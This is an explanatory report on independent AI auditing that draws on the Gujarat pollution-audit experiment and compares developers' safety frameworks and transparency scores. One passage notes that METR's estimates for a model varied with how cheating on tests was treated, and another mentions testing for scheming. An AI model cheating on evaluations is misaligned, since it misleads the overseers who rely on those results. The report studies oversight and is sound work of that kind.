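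The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. The average depends partly on a few extreme readings. When the researchers capped the top 1%, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

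### Why the effect of pay alone is uncertain

The experiment does not prove that auditors become honest when their clients stop paying them, because the researchers also changed who chose the auditor, how much the auditor was paid and whether anyone checked the work. They had too few plants to test each change separately. The average fee nearly doubled, so the effect of who paid is hard to separate from the effect of the higher fee.

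The changes probably also depended on each other. A well-paid auditor could still take a bribe if nobody re-checked the readings, and re-checks would do less good if plants could keep hiring the most lenient firm.

Weaker evidence suggests that checking mattered. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, though something else could have changed at the same time. Audit firms that the colleges had recently re-checked also became more accurate at plants in the usual system, perhaps because they realised they might be checked there too.

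Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now matches auditors with plants, so neither auditors nor officials can choose. Plants can no longer shop around for an auditor, but they still pay for their audits, at a fixed price. J-PAL gives no accuracy figures for the statewide scheme, so it is unclear whether it works as well as the version in the experiment.

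### How AI audit researchers use the evidence

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) draw on the Gujarat experiment to argue that companies should not choose or directly pay the people who audit their AI systems. They also cite evidence that car owners who can choose their inspector tend to pick a lenient one, and an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits that found inspectors were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before. Rotating auditors has had mixed results, because auditors who move on take valuable knowledge of the company with them.

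The paper recommends that a regulator or accreditation body choose AI auditors, or that a central fund pay them, with an oversight board to discipline those who break the rules. This would be a big change, since six of the ten American third-party audit schemes that Raji and colleagues compare let the audited party choose and pay the auditor. They also describe an AI case that resembles the old system in Gujarat. HireVue, which sells hiring software, commissioned an audit of its own product, controlled the scope and required people to sign an NDA before reading the results.

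Letting a public body appoint private auditors would have drawbacks. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) warns that the extra bureaucracy could cause delays, and that private auditors might get less access than a government body would. Conflicts of interest could also remain if the auditor sells the developer other services. This could apply to Apollo, which is now developing commercial products.

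*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes more modest safeguards. Lead auditors should own no direct equity in the company they audit, and everyone else involved should disclose any they hold. The paper does not recommend excluding all experts with such ties, because too few qualified people might be left. It also suggests that when the client pays for an audit, publishing the terms may improve its quality.

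### What carries over to AI testing

Re-checks would be the easiest part of the Gujarat system to copy, because a saved version of a model, unlike a factory's waste water, does not change from week to week. A second group could repeat part of an evaluation on the same version. A central fund would also be fairly simple. Developers could pay into it according to their revenue, and a public body could use the money to hire testers at fixed fees.

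But paying testers from a central fund would solve less of the problem in AI than it might in Gujarat, because an AI developer can usually turn a tester away without breaking any law. A plant in Gujarat that submitted no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, although about three in ten still submitted none each year. AI testers paid from the fund would still have a reason to stay on good terms with developers. METR, for example, already refuses developers' money but still depends on them for access.

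Random assignment would be harder in AI testing. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms worked in the two regions, all measuring the same kinds of pollutants. AI developers rely on a handful of groups with different specialities, so it would make no sense to assign a biology group to test for scheming. A public body could still choose the group, though not at random. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn a client's business. Longer assignments would also suit AI testers, who often have too little time with a model.

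The greatest difference is in what the auditors measure. Gujarat had a legal limit for particles in smoke, 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and a standard way to measure them, so the researchers could identify a false report of compliance. Tests of AI models often have neither. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied enormously depending on how METR treated cheating, and OpenAI would not tell METR what score on its biology tests would count as dangerous.

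Two AI testers may disagree because one used better prompts or had a larger budget, so paying testers a bonus when their results match a re-check could reward agreement more than accuracy. Missing a jailbreak that someone else later finds is not evidence of dishonesty.

The Gujarat auditors also cheated in an unusually crude way, by making up readings. There is no public evidence that AI evaluation groups do this. The more likely problems are tests that are too narrow or too short, and findings that the developer does not let the group publish. Changing who pays would not fix these problems unless the new payer also set the scope of the tests and decided what to publish.

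A similar experiment on AI testers would be difficult because there are so few models. If six developers each launched four important models a year and a public body chose the testers for half of the models, each group would have only 12. If false reassurance were as common as in Gujarat and the reform worked as well, three or four of the 12 models whose developers chose the testers would get a falsely reassuring report, compared with one or none of the other 12. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, so researchers would need several years of results.

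### What developers promise in their safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's published policy for identifying and controlling catastrophic risks from its models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "may consider". Two researchers first scored the frameworks, and two others reviewed the scores for consistency.

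| Developer | Overall | Replication of capability tests by outsiders | Sharing of test results | Use of external auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 50% | 90% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 25% | 75% | 50% |
| G42 | 24% | 0% | 25% | 90% |
| Meta | 21% | 10% | 25% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 10% | 75% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
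| xAI | 16% | 10% | 25% | 10% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% | 0% | 50% | 25% |

Developers promised much more about sharing their own results with governments, staff and the public than about letting outsiders repeat the tests. Five of the 12 developers scored zero for outside replication. Anthropic and OpenAI did better, but they left themselves free to decide whether to involve outsiders.

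The scores for external auditors need careful reading. G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, scored highest because it promised annual external audits of whether it complies with its framework. The study's authors disclose that they work or worked at SaferAI, which helped write that framework. Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures, so the reviewer would not have to judge whether the safeguards worked.

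All 12 companies scored zero on whether they promise to let outsiders write their reports independently and without suppression. Full marks on this criterion would raise a company's overall score by only about 0.2 percentage points, so the overall scores are a poor guide to how freely outside testers can report. The EU code's ban on retaliating against certain evaluators did not count, because the study scored only the frameworks.

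A company may also do more or less than it promises. OpenAI scored 25% for replication, although outside groups regularly test its models with their own methods. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without a model card. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that only independent auditing could reveal whether companies keep their commitments. Their 2026 revision still scores Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026.

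### What developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored companies out of 100 on what they tell the public about their main models and business practices. The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven submitted reports about themselves, and the researchers gathered the information for the other six, including Anthropic.

Developers earn points for disclosing specific facts. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of the index, gave OpenAI a point for naming the program that collects web pages for training and explaining how website owners can block it, but none for describing its data filtering as "rigorous".

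The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba were in the middle, averaging 36. IBM's score measures how much it disclosed, not how thoroughly outsiders tested its models.

The average had been 58 in 2024. Changes to the scoring criteria and the addition of new companies may explain part of the fall, but some companies did withdraw information. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points and Anthropic's by 5.

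Wan and colleagues found that companies usually published test results for their models' abilities and risks, but often gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. Only some companies allowed third parties to test their models before release. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers could not tell how much a model might have memorised. Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI overall, but left out two things that OpenAI disclosed, one of which was information about its AI bug bounty.

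The index's item on access to training data requires third parties to be financially independent of the developer. If the same rule applied to model testing, a group that accepted OpenAI's fees would not qualify, and METR's eligibility would depend on whether free tokens count as financial support.

Companies that had signed the EU code scored slightly higher than the others, mostly because they disclosed more about topics such as their usage policies. The difference therefore gives little evidence that the code had improved disclosure of outside tests by the end of 2025, before enforcement began.
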